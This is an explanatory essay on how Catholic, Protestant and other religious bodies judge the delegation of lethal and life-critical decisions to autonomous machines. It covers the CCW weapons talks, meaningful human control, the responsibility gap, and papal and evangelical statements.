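# Religious positions on letting machines make lethal and life-critical decisions

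## What is delegated to a machine, and who speaks for a religion?

Armed forces, hospitals and carmakers use software to make, or help make, life-or-death decisions. Catholic, Protestant, Islamic, Jewish and Buddhist bodies and scholars have taken positions on how much of this decision-making a machine may do. War has drawn the most attention. For more than ten years, states have debated weapons that pick their own targets, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. Medicine and driving raise a related question because they also involve life-critical decisions, in which a wrong choice can kill. Examples include the choice of treatment, triage ranking (the order in which patients get care) and a car's emergency manoeuvre.

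The positions are hard to compare because "autonomous" can describe machines that do very different things, and "the Church" or "Islam" can refer to speakers with very different standing. A pope writing a teaching letter and a professor writing an article may reach the same conclusion about a weapon, but a believer owes their statements different degrees of deference.

### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

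A hospital program that recommends a drug dose only advises, because the physician reads the figure, may disagree with it, and writes the prescription. A car in assist mode steers and brakes by itself while a driver supervises and can take the wheel. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can circle for hours, and when it detects an enemy radar, it attacks without anyone approving the strike.

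The hospital and car examples come from Rabbi Daniel Nevins's *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a ruling on machines in Jewish law. When he wrote it, most self-driving cars still ran in assist mode. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so a car too may act alone.

Military writers describe the same differences by a person's place in "the loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they can watch and cancel it, and out of the loop if they learn of it only afterwards. If the person does nothing, because they are distracted or the radio link has failed, a weapon with a human on the loop still fires, while one with a human in the loop does not.

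A supervised weapon can therefore still be autonomous, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy also does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a rule.

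Whether a weapon has a human in the loop or on the loop depends on procedure as well as engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. As long as that procedure is in place, a human is in the loop.

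The CCW's expert group instead focused on capability. On 4 September 2026 it agreed by consensus to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. Just before the group adopted the text, its chair stated for the record that only a system's capability matters, not its purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, an Altius would seem to count even when an operator approves every strike. The international lawyer Aurel Sari warned in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording may also cover sensors and analysis software that could feed into an attack. So a bishop and a jurist who both condemn "autonomous weapons" may mean different machines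 unless they define the term.

A machine that only gives advice can also end up making the decision. A tired doctor who accepts every recommended dose still has the right to decide but no longer uses it. Researchers call the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily automation bias. Approval can also become outdated before the machine acts on it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but much less clearly a search for each tank that might once have belonged to it.

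### Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

Cases like the scattered tanks explain why many critics ask about the quality of control as well as the operator's position. Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that a person must understand, direct and answer for each use of force.

How well people can understand a weapon depends on how it behaves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, regards testing in realistic and variable conditions as essential to that understanding. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC also asked that a weapon's functions for choosing and attacking targets be adequately predictable and reliable. An officer who cannot anticipate what a weapon will hit does not control it in any useful sense.

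For direction, the most detailed list is in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the CCW's expert group has since revised. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not significantly modify its own mission without human intervention, including by learning while in use. Someone should be able to switch it off in time, or else it should disable itself. All of this should happen under a responsible chain of command, so that someone is accountable for the result.

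Nothing on that list requires a person to approve each strike. A commander could satisfy it by setting the area, hours and types of target in advance and then letting the weapon operate. Whether such control is "meaningful" depends largely on whether one use of force means a single shot or the whole operation.

Governments disagree about how much control humans must keep over a weapon. In the September session, Turkey's delegation recorded its understanding that references to control do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. At a meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the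 Law That Governs Them*, the lawyer Elliot Winter listed scholars' proposals, which range from a power to cancel or suspend an attack to direct control "at all times". He preferred the strict end of that range because AI systems pick up biases from their data and designers.

A religious body that calls for "meaningful human control" is for now endorsing a standard whose content governments have not agreed on. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) accepts either that phrase or the one in the UN draft, provided that the text bans systems that inherently lack such control. No such ban exists yet. In November 2026 the CCW's 128 member states failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Their experts will draft an instrument in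 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

The demand that somebody answer for a killing raises the problem of the responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held to account because a machine made the choice. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known military version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon that learns from experience kills soldiers who have already surrendered. Its programmers could not have foreseen this and had warned buyers that the system might err. The commander did not order the killing and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless if it cannot suffer.

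One reply is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon has already done wrong, whatever the weapon then does. That seems right if the commander knew of the danger, but it helps less if a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. A sceptic will call this an ordinary accident, like a brake failure, for which there may also be no one to blame. Those who believe there is a responsibility gap answer that the weapon, unlike a brake, selects its target.

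In law, by contrast, the 2025 draft includes a clause that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". In a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, referred to "supposed" accountability gaps when he described the case for new rules. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the clause but found it insufficient, arguing that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The campaigners have a point, because naming the person who must stand trial does not make that person deserve the blame, and much of the religious argument is about what people deserve.

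### Which religious texts count, and for whom

Religious positions on these questions appear in at least eight kinds of text, which differ in who issues them and in what they can require of a believer.

| Type of text | Issuer | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| Papal encyclical | The pope | Catholics owe it religious assent, though it is rarely infallible |
| Note from a Vatican office | A department of the Holy See | Binds Catholics less strongly than an encyclical; its weight depends on its subject and on the pope's approval |
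| Church assembly's resolution | Delegates of one denomination | Varies with the church's constitution; often advisory for congregations and members |
| Resolution of a council of Islamic jurists | Jurists who deliberate together | Persuasive; a state may choose to give it legal force |
| Fatwa | A qualified jurist or a fatwa office | Usually advisory; stronger for those who have committed themselves to that jurist |
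| Rabbinic responsum | A rabbi, sometimes with a committee's approval | Binds those who accept that rabbi's authority |
| Statement by a lay Buddhist organisation | The organisation's leadership | None as religious law |
| Article by one scholar | Its author | None; it persuades or it does not |

Among these traditions, only the Catholic Church has one central teaching authority, the magisterium, which belongs to the pope and the bishops united with him. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*, a report on Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, explains that an encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and one of the most significant documents he can issue. In *Lumen gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council asked Catholics for a religious submission of mind and will to papal teaching even where the pope does not speak infallibly. This is less than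 the assent of faith that a dogma requires.

Other Catholic texts need more careful reading. The Holy See, the Church's central government, takes part in diplomacy as a state does, and a speech by its delegate in Geneva is primarily a diplomatic act. A papal academy can convene experts and publish declarations, but it has no teaching authority of its own. Even within one authoritative document, some statements carry more weight than others. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), their document on nuclear weapons, the US bishops wrote that universal moral principles bind everyone, but that Catholics may in good conscience disagree with the bishops' judgements on particular policies. By the same reasoning, a Catholic could accept that nobody may attack the innocent and still doubt that a given treaty is the best way to protect them.

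Authority of this kind does not guarantee obedience. Paul VI upheld the ban on artificial contraception in his 1968 encyclical *Humanae vitae*, but many Catholics have used contraceptives ever since.

Protestant churches have no office that can teach on behalf of all of them. Many take positions by a vote of delegates, and each church's constitution determines how much authority the vote has. A resolution of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, expresses the view of the delegates at that year's meeting and cannot bind the self-governing congregations. In the United Methodist Church, only the General Conference may speak officially for the denomination, but its resolutions are not church law. The World Council of Churches has more than 350 member churches, and its constitution allows it to advise them but not to legislate for them.

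Islamic jurisprudence, or fiqh, is the reasoning jurists use to derive rulings from the sources of Islamic law. A fatwa is one jurist's answer to a question. Unlike a judge's verdict, it is not ordinarily binding, and a Sunni Muslim who doubts it may ask another jurist. Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest Shia group, follow a senior jurist whose rulings they treat as binding on themselves, but several such jurists are active at once and they can disagree.

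Councils pool this authority. The preamble of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a general ruling on AI, cites earlier resolutions, commissioned research papers and a debate among members at a session in Doha. The academy belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, which has 57 member states, so its resolutions have a wider base than any one jurist's opinion, but the academy cannot overrule a jurist who reads the sources differently.

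A responsum is a rabbi's reasoned written answer to a question of Jewish religious law, or halakhah. Nevins's responsum opens with the questions put to him, including whether autonomous systems should make life-or-death decisions. A committee of the Conservative movement approved it in June 2019 by 18 votes to none. (Conservative Judaism stands between Orthodoxy and Reform, and its name is not political.) Approval does not make an answer final, because the committee needs only six votes to approve a responsum and can therefore approve two that contradict each other, as it did in 2006 on homosexuality. Each Conservative rabbi remains the authority for his or her own congregation, and Orthodox Jews do not recognise the committee at all. Nevins also remarked that halakhic authorities had so far hardly engaged with machine ethics.

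Buddhism has no court or council whose rulings bind all its schools. Monks and nuns must follow a monastic code because they accepted ordination. Laypeople undertake precepts as a personal discipline, and the first is a commitment not to take life. Soka Gakkai International, a lay movement that began in Japan, campaigns against autonomous weapons. It can set policy for its own organisation but not for a Sri Lankan monastery or a Tibetan teacher.

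This is why "Islam says" or "Judaism says" is usually an overstatement. The phrases do little harm where a tradition has long agreed, as both have that murder is a grave wrong. But to judge a new kind of weapon, a jurist or rabbi must first decide which old rule applies to it, and equally learned colleagues may choose a different one. "A committee of Conservative rabbis approved this answer in 2019" is clumsier than "Judaism says", but readers can see from it whose judgement it was and who is free to reject it.

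## Why does the Catholic Church reject machine decisions to kill?

The Catholic Church holds that taking a life requires a moral judgement, which only a person can make, so nobody may leave the decision to a machine. The Holy See's diplomats argued this in Geneva for more than a decade before Leo XIV put the position into an encyclical in May 2026. The core claim barely changed in that time, but the Church added reasons for it and applied it to a wider range of decisions.

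### From Geneva to the G7

In May 2014, at the first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons held by the CCW's member states, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, said that even a well-programmed machine could not replace human beings in decisions over life and death. His successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, supported a ban at a UN conference in 2018. His words in The Catholic Herald's *Vatican calls for end to 'killer robots' arms race* (2025) are more political than philosophical. He wanted states to act promptly to prevent an arms race and rising inequality and instability.

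Pope Francis made a philosophical argument on 14 June 2024, when he became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can also decide, which for Francis involves the heart and practical wisdom. He gave the example of a judge who must say whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. A program can estimate the prisoner's risk of reoffending from his or her record and other data, but it sorts people into categories, and the prisoner may change and surprise everyone.

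Francis then asked the leaders to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons and eventually to ban their use. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said. By his own distinction, machines can choose but cannot decide, so his wording applies to what they actually do. If he had said "decide" instead, a defender of these weapons could have replied that no machine ever does, because the commander who launched it made the decision.

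Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who later held Jurkovič's post, used that other verb in Geneva in late August 2024, about two months after the summit, when he said that no machine should ever "make the decision" to take a human life, according to the Catholic Herald. He probably did not mean this wording as a concession, since in the same speech he asked for human control over the choices that AI programs make. He also called for a moratorium on developing weapons that can fire without human intervention. A moratorium is less than a permanent ban, but a government can start one without waiting for a treaty.

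The United States, the largest military power, was moving the other way. In a January 2026 memo, its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to bring AI and autonomy more fully into their planning, tactics and experiments. The Catholic news site Crux reported the memo alongside a statement that the Holy See made soon afterwards at the Conference on Disarmament, another forum in Geneva.

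### Moral agency in *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note by its departments for doctrine and for culture and education, sets out the reasoning at length. Francis approved it in January 2025. The note bases its argument about weapons on moral agency. It describes a moral agent as someone who acts freely, accepts the consequences and can listen to a conscience, and holds that humans are moral agents and machines are not. It calls lethal autonomous weapons a "cause for grave ethical concern" because they lack the human capacity for moral judgement.

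The departments also raised the responsibility gap, which arises because systems that learn can reach their results in ways nobody can reconstruct. They wanted the people who make decisions using AI to keep ultimate responsibility, with accountability at each stage of the process. They argued that remote control has already made people less aware of the devastation weapons cause. Autonomous weapons, they said, make war easier to wage, which works against the principle that war must be a last resort, and could set off an arms race.

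Some of these arguments are easier to answer than others. The claim that autonomous weapons make war more likely is empirical, and a government might reply that its own weapons would deter an attack. The argument about dulled awareness was first made against remotely piloted drones, and it applies to them at least as well. Better records and clearer law could reduce the accountability problem. Only the argument from agency would hold no matter how much the engineering improved, and only if the departments are right about what machines can never do.

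*Antiqua et Nova* is less consistent than its conclusion suggests about whether AI's limits are permanent. It describes AI as "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework", which sounds like a permanent limit. The next paragraph says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" leaves open the possibility that a future machine could. Most of the note supports a permanent limit, since it ties human intelligence to a body, relationships and lived experience.

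The departments wanted to prohibit the use of systems that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention, but they did not reject all military AI. They accepted that its analytical abilities could help nations seek peace and ensure security, and they asked for the highest level of ethical scrutiny when armed forces put it into weapons.

### The argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV (2026) gave the position the authority of an encyclical in *Magnifica Humanitas*, which discusses weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200. The central argument is in paragraph 198, which the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops quotes in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). Leo wrote that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. He concluded that it is impermissible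 to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems.

The argument assumes that artificial systems have none of those things. Leo defends the assumption in paragraph 99, where he writes that they have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what responsibility means. He treats this limit as permanent, while *Antiqua et Nova* had left that question slightly open. A philosopher who thinks a machine could one day have experiences will reject this step, and the rest of the argument gives them no other reason to accept the conclusion.

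The argument also assumes that each killing requires a moral judgement about that particular attack, and that a general judgement made in advance is not enough. For example, a naval commander might check that a patch of sea contains no civilian ships, then set a weapon to attack any warship that enters it during the next hour. The commander has used his conscience and accepts responsibility, but he has not judged the particular ship that the weapon sinks, whose crew may have been trying to surrender.

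Leo's phrase about recognising the other as a person explains why that omission might matter. It probably means that someone must know enough about the situation, at the time of the attack, to notice a reason to hold fire and to act on it. On that reading, the commander's hour at sea is probably too long. The same reasoning fits the Holy See's opposition to anti-personnel landmines, which explode without anyone judging who has stepped on them. The Holy See joined the 1997 treaty that bans them. Leo's phrase cannot mean that an attacker must see each victim, because a gunner who shells a distant trench sees nobody, and the Church has never taught that all artillery is forbidden.

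The US bishops make the same distinction between autonomous weapons and drones that human operators control remotely, and they apply the ban on entrusting decisions to machines to the autonomous weapons. Yet they also quote Leo's warning that technology lowers the moral threshold of conflict when it allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings". This is an objection to distance, so it also applies to bombers and long-range missiles, though a drone pilot with a good camera may see a victim's face more clearly than a bomber crew could.

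Leo gives three criteria for judging military AI: personal responsibility, time for judgement and the protection of civilians. In paragraph 200 he then sets three requirements that he treats as non-negotiable, according to Cusimano Love (2026) in *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*. Every use of force must be traceable to human decisions, so that blame cannot be "collapsed into 'the machine'". Lethal force must stay under human control, and states need a shared international framework to curb the arms race. According to the US bishops' summary, this framework should also protect civilians and infrastructure. Cusimano Love, a political scientist and consultant to the Holy See's mission at the UN, writes as a well-informed ally.

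The requirement of human control has the most exact wording. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes Leo as writing that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". Because of the word "or", the rule covers automated processes even when they aren't opaque, so a company could not satisfy it by explaining every step by which its weapon picks a target.

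Leo's best-known phrase, that AI must be "disarmed", covers more than weapons. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, he compared the task to nuclear disarmament, for which the Church has long worked. But in paragraph 110, which Cusimano Love quotes, he also applies the word to commercial and geopolitical competition: the race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, and the assumption that technical power confers a right to govern. A state could therefore give up all autonomous weapons without disarming AI in his sense.

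### Why instil values in a machine that cannot judge?

In paragraph 198 Leo also wants people to instil values in AI systems, though he has just denied that such systems are capable of moral judgement. The two claims are consistent if a machine can embody a value without holding it. For example, the designers of a program that helps officers plan air strikes might make it mark every hospital on the map and prevent it from ranking suspects by ethnicity. The designers' concern for those things would then shape what the officer sees. The Vatican's earlier *Antiqua et Nova* makes the general point that products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them.

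On this reading, good values make a machine a safer adviser but do not qualify it to act alone. Leo also worries about who picks the values. Cusimano Love cites his warning in paragraph 107 that making AI more moral will not be enough while a handful of people define what is moral. Leo returned to this concern in an August 2026 speech published by the Vatican (2026), asking for oversight at local, national and international levels so that "no single ideology or interest dictates the values" in AI systems.

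Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the release of the encyclical, and according to Cusimano Love he regularly consults Catholic thinkers about the ethics of the company's models. If Leo is right, that work could make a model more trustworthy for many uses, but it could never make the model fit to select a human target.

### The address of 30 October 2026

Leo restated the position five months later to AI scientists and other guests of the Pontifical Academy for Life. He said that the future of AI depends on human choices, including the choice to reject some applications. He also said that machines are tools, not persons, and that certain decisions must never be delegated. He added that the benefits of AI must serve everyone, and that many of the ethical principles are already known but the institutions that can put them into practice are missing.

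Leo's remarks on proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality bear directly on the responsibility gap. He objected that this status could obscure human responsibility and leave those who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". A bereaved family could win its case against such an entity without ever facing the people who built or launched the weapon.

He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on autonomous weapons. Others had also urged them to act. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, recalled that in August the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross had called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" that the world was dangerously close to crossing.

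The Vatican published the speech in several languages, and the English and Italian versions describe the human role differently. In the English version, which *Report from the Vatican* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes at length, decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to human "oversight". The Italian version, Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), uses *controllo*, which can mean control or checking. An operator on the loop exercises oversight but may not exercise the control that the encyclical demands. The English version also warns about people on a "target list", where the Italian has a list of suspects. Leo cites paragraphs 198 to 200 of the encyclical at this point, so it is safer to read "oversight" in light of those paragraphs than as relaxing them.

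### Missile defence, quick approvals and decisions outside war

Neither the encyclical passage nor the US bishops' guide to it mentions missile defence, where many armed forces already rely on automatic fire. A ship under attack by fast missiles may have only seconds to respond. An interceptor that destroys only unmanned objects seems compatible with Leo's argument, because his reasons concern the recognition of persons. He also still accepts a right of self-defence. Taken literally, however, "irreversible decisions" would include destroying a missile.

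It can be hard to be sure that the object is unmanned. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A system that might make this mistake makes lethal decisions, whatever its purpose. Leo's criterion of time for judgement would then apply, and an automatic mode could be acceptable only where nobody has reason to expect crewed aircraft.

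Human approval can be too quick to meet Leo's test, which asks for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", as well as time for judgement. In April 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military answered that its analysts examine targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the procedure failed Leo's test even though a human reviewed each target, because 20 seconds is hardly enough to read a file. Leo sets no minimum time, however, and the time needed depends on what the person already knows. A pilot who has watched a building all morning may need only a second to confirm an attack.

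The phrase "lethal or otherwise irreversible" treats killing as one example of a larger class, which raises the question of decisions outside war. Leo was writing about armed conflict, so the nearest other examples are acts such as destroying a dam. But in October he relied on the same paragraphs when he spoke about freedom and border databases, so he evidently does not confine their principle to the battlefield. It is more sensible to read the rule as protecting people from irreversible harm than as requiring a human judgement on the spot for every irreversible decision. The broader rule would apply even to an automatic shutdown at a chemical plant that ruins the equipment but saves the workers, and it is hard to believe that Leo meant that. The narrower reading still leaves questions for Catholic teaching on medicine.

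### Is just war theory "outdated"?

The most disputed sentence in the encyclical is about just war theory, not AI. In paragraph 192 Leo wrote that the theory, "all too often" used to justify any kind of war, "is now outdated". He added that this was "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". The just war tradition, which goes back to Augustine in the fifth century and Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth, holds that a state may fight only under strict conditions and only by permitted means. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, lists conditions for armed defence: the aggressor must be doing lasting, grave and certain damage, other means must have failed, there must be serious prospects of success, and the fighting must not cause worse evils than it removes.

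The sentence appeared during a dispute over the American war against Iran. Leo had said that Christ's disciples were never on the side of those who drop bombs, and Vice President JD Vance had told him to be "careful" about theology. Theologians in the National Catholic Register's *Does Pope Leo Reject Just-War Teaching?* had already defended the pope that spring, arguing that he condemned all war except legitimate defence, as his recent predecessors had done. The word "outdated" made that defence harder, as did a remark Leo made to journalists a few days after the encyclical. *Pope moves to clarify when wars are justified* (Roberts, 2026) quotes him: "The notion of a just war no longer applies." Leo argued that those who developed the theory could not have imagined modern weapons.

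Several Catholic scholars of war nevertheless deny that Leo abandoned the just war tradition. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, which names the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser as allies, observes that Leo himself uses just war criteria to analyse new military technology. The encyclical supports them, since it keeps self-defence and insists on the protection of civilians. These are two main parts of the tradition, and Leo would have had little reason to retain them if he wanted to abandon the whole tradition.

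Cusimano Love also thinks the Church has not abandoned just war theory, but she gives it a smaller place. She says the Church's majority position is a "just peace" tradition, which aims to prevent and end wars, and that just war thinking was added later to limit violence. She cites Ukraine's defence against Russia as a war that Leo's exception covers. She expects Leo to restore Augustine's emphasis on peace rather than discard the theory. Some Catholic peace groups want the Church to drop the theory entirely, as it dropped its support for the death penalty.

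Critics take the word "outdated" literally. *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (Word on Fire, 2026) calls it ironic that Leo, an Augustinian, should step away from a theory that Augustine began, and from most of Church history. Some of the pope's supporters read him similarly but approve. In *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition* (2026), Cardinal Robert McElroy, the archbishop of Washington, welcomed "tremendous progress" in moving nonviolence and peace-building towards the centre of Catholic teaching.

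The Vatican has not settled the matter. In June, Leo gathered the cardinals to discuss when war is justified, and the head of the Vatican's doctrine office used the meeting to condemn just war arguments for preventive wars (Catholic Culture, *DDF prefect condemns just-war justifications for preventive wars*). In November, *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?* (Mathis, 2026) described a review still under way and cited a writer in The Atlantic who thought the Church's task was to produce a "successor theory". For now, the scholars' reading fits the encyclical best because it explains both halves of Leo's sentence. On that reading, he rejects the theory as a licence for war but keeps the limits it imposes. The remark to journalists supports the opposite reading, but an informal comment has far less authority than an encyclical.

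The ban on machine decisions to kill does not depend on how this dispute ends, because pacifists and just war theorists can both accept its main premise, which concerns conscience. *Pope Leo, AI, and Just War Theory* (2026), published in August by the conservative American outlet The Daily Signal, defends just war theory and rejects absolute pacifism, yet arrives at rules close to Leo's. Under its rules, humans should decide whether to use force, approve lethal targeting, keep the ability to abort an attack, and preserve records so that they can be held to account. The article cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with approval, although US policy does not require a human in the loop.

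The dispute matters more for a country that is fighting in self-defence. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that autonomous drones and similar technologies were "fundamental to our victory", in an interview cited by The Catholic Herald. The just war tradition treats the right to fight and the right way to fight as separate questions, so a just cause does not excuse a forbidden weapon. Leo needs that separation to keep his exception for self-defence from overriding his rule about machines. It will not satisfy a general who believes that refusing such weapons means losing to an invader who uses them and leaving civilians under occupation. The shared international framework Leo calls for would ease the general's problem if both sides complied, but in paragraph 198 he does not make the prohibition conditional on one.

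## Why do Protestant bodies differ on autonomous weapons?

Protestants have no central authority to settle the question, and their two best-known positions on autonomous weapons conflict. The World Council of Churches (WCC), which has Orthodox as well as Protestant members, wants a treaty that bans the weapons before they spread. The public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention would let armed forces use AI under the rules of just war. Pacifism explains only part of the difference, because some evangelicals have argued for a ban on just war grounds. Trust in governments and expectations about civilian deaths matter at least as much.

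### The World Council of Churches' case for a ban

The World Council of Churches (WCC) recommended a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons at its 2013 assembly in Busan, South Korea, as it recalled in *Action now to stop killer robots in future*. Peter Prove, director of its international affairs commission, said that nobody could in good conscience "outsource to a machine the judgment, the responsibility and the accountability" for taking a life. In November 2019, the WCC's executive committee asked member churches to press their governments for an international ban.

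Jerry Pillay, a South African Presbyterian and general secretary of the World Council of Churches, explained the reasoning in a 2026 address to the interfaith organisation Religions for Peace. He said machines could never acquire the moral reasoning, empathy and understanding of context that a person needs to respect human dignity and the laws of war. Suppose a soldier sees a man with a rifle on a hillside. She may understand from the context that he is guarding goats. If he is an enemy, empathy may make her reluctant to shoot, and she may decide on moral grounds to hold fire even where the law would let her kill him.

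Understanding context is the easiest of the three abilities to test, and engineers may well improve it in machines. Pillay's case would then depend on the other two, and he gives no argument for his claim that machines can never have them. But he also objects for a reason that does not depend on what machines can do. He believes that human dignity comes from God, and that handing a machine a decision that could kill or injure someone undermines that dignity.

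His account of meaningful human control is less strict than this reasoning suggests. He wants people to be able to interrupt a weapon at any stage, operators to understand it fully, and humans to remain accountable. A weapon with a human on the loop might meet the first condition. The second is much harder, because few operators fully understand even a conventional missile, let alone software that has learned from data.

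It is also unclear which weapons the ban would cover. The campaign that the WCC supports wants to ban "fully autonomous" weapons pre-emptively, but autonomous weapons such as the Harpy drone already exist. The ban would be pre-emptive only if "fully autonomous" means more autonomous than the Harpy.

Pillay also appealed to Just Peace, the WCC's approach to war, which puts preventing violence and repairing injustice ahead of deciding when a state may fight. In 2011, the WCC's *An Ecumenical Call to Just Peace* called reliance on the concept of a just war obsolete, 15 years before Leo XIV called the theory outdated. But it also recognised the United Nations' authority to use military force within international law. The WCC is therefore not pacifist, though some of its member churches are.

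### What the evangelical statement permits

The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, launched the 12-article *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019. More than 60 people signed it, including pastors, seminary professors, and current and former presidents of the convention. Jason Thacker, who led the project, wrote in the ERLC's *Nine months later* that the drafters were not claiming to speak for all evangelicals.

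In Article 10, on war, the signatories ask that love of neighbour and just war principles govern military AI. They accept that AI might save lives and better protect non-combatants, but deny that "human agency or moral culpability in war can be delegated to AI". They also require human "oversight or review" of any lethal action "conducted or substantially enabled" by AI, a condition that appears in The Gospel Coalition's *Why Christians Should Lead the Ban on Killer Robots*.

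The word "conducted" implies that AI may carry out an attack as well as help plan one. "Oversight" fits a human on the loop, but "review" could happen after the attack, when the human was out of the loop. Read literally, the condition permits autonomous weapons as long as somebody examines what they do. The denial about agency suggests the opposite, since a commander who lets a weapon pick its targets seems to have delegated some agency to it. The signatories could reply that the commander exercised that agency by launching the weapon.

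Elsewhere in the statement they welcome AI as an aid to moral decision-making because it "excels at processing data and making determinations", as Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported from the launch. Pillay would presumably accept the data processing. The two sides disagree about how consequential a determination can be before a person has to make it.

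### Evangelicals since 2019

The Southern Baptist Convention's 2023 resolution on AI called for "the utmost care and discernment", according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, but set no rule for weapons. A former head of the convention's Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission wrote in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that such resolutions are a serious indicator of where Southern Baptists agree. By that measure, the 2023 resolution gives little evidence of their views on autonomous weapons.

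Individual evangelicals have been more specific, and several want more than Article 10 requires. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, cited the article in support of a ban. It appealed to the just war rule of discrimination, which forbids deliberate attacks on people who pose no threat. It argued that God gave humans a moral sense for recognising real threats, and that no pattern-matching algorithm can do the same. This argument is stronger for some weapons than for others. A weapon that targets gunmen in a town may easily mistake a bystander for one, while a weapon that targets warships far out at sea will encounter few bystanders.

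Andrew Walker, an ethicist at the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, argued in National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026) that AI may identify targets and sift intelligence, but a human must authorise the killing. He wrote as the Pentagon was preparing to stop working with Anthropic, which did not want its technology used autonomously. Walker said future drones should keep a trigger that a human activates. He cited Genesis 9:6, which sets a penalty for shedding human blood because God made humans in his image, and argued that even an enemy is a person and not a "dataset". His rule would be stricter than US military policy, which requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", though he thought the policy already required human authorisation.

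In *An Evangelical Update to Just War Theory*, a response to Leo's encyclical published in First Things, an evangelical military chaplain bases the argument on the command to love one's enemies. As a young naval officer on night watch in the Black Sea, the chaplain imagined an officer of about the same age aboard the Russian ship following them, and felt less animosity but the same sense of duty. The chaplain argues that a just war requires both love and recognition of human dignity, and that AI is capable of neither. But the chaplain objects just as strongly to killing with a joystick from thousands of miles away, so the argument is against distance as much as autonomy.

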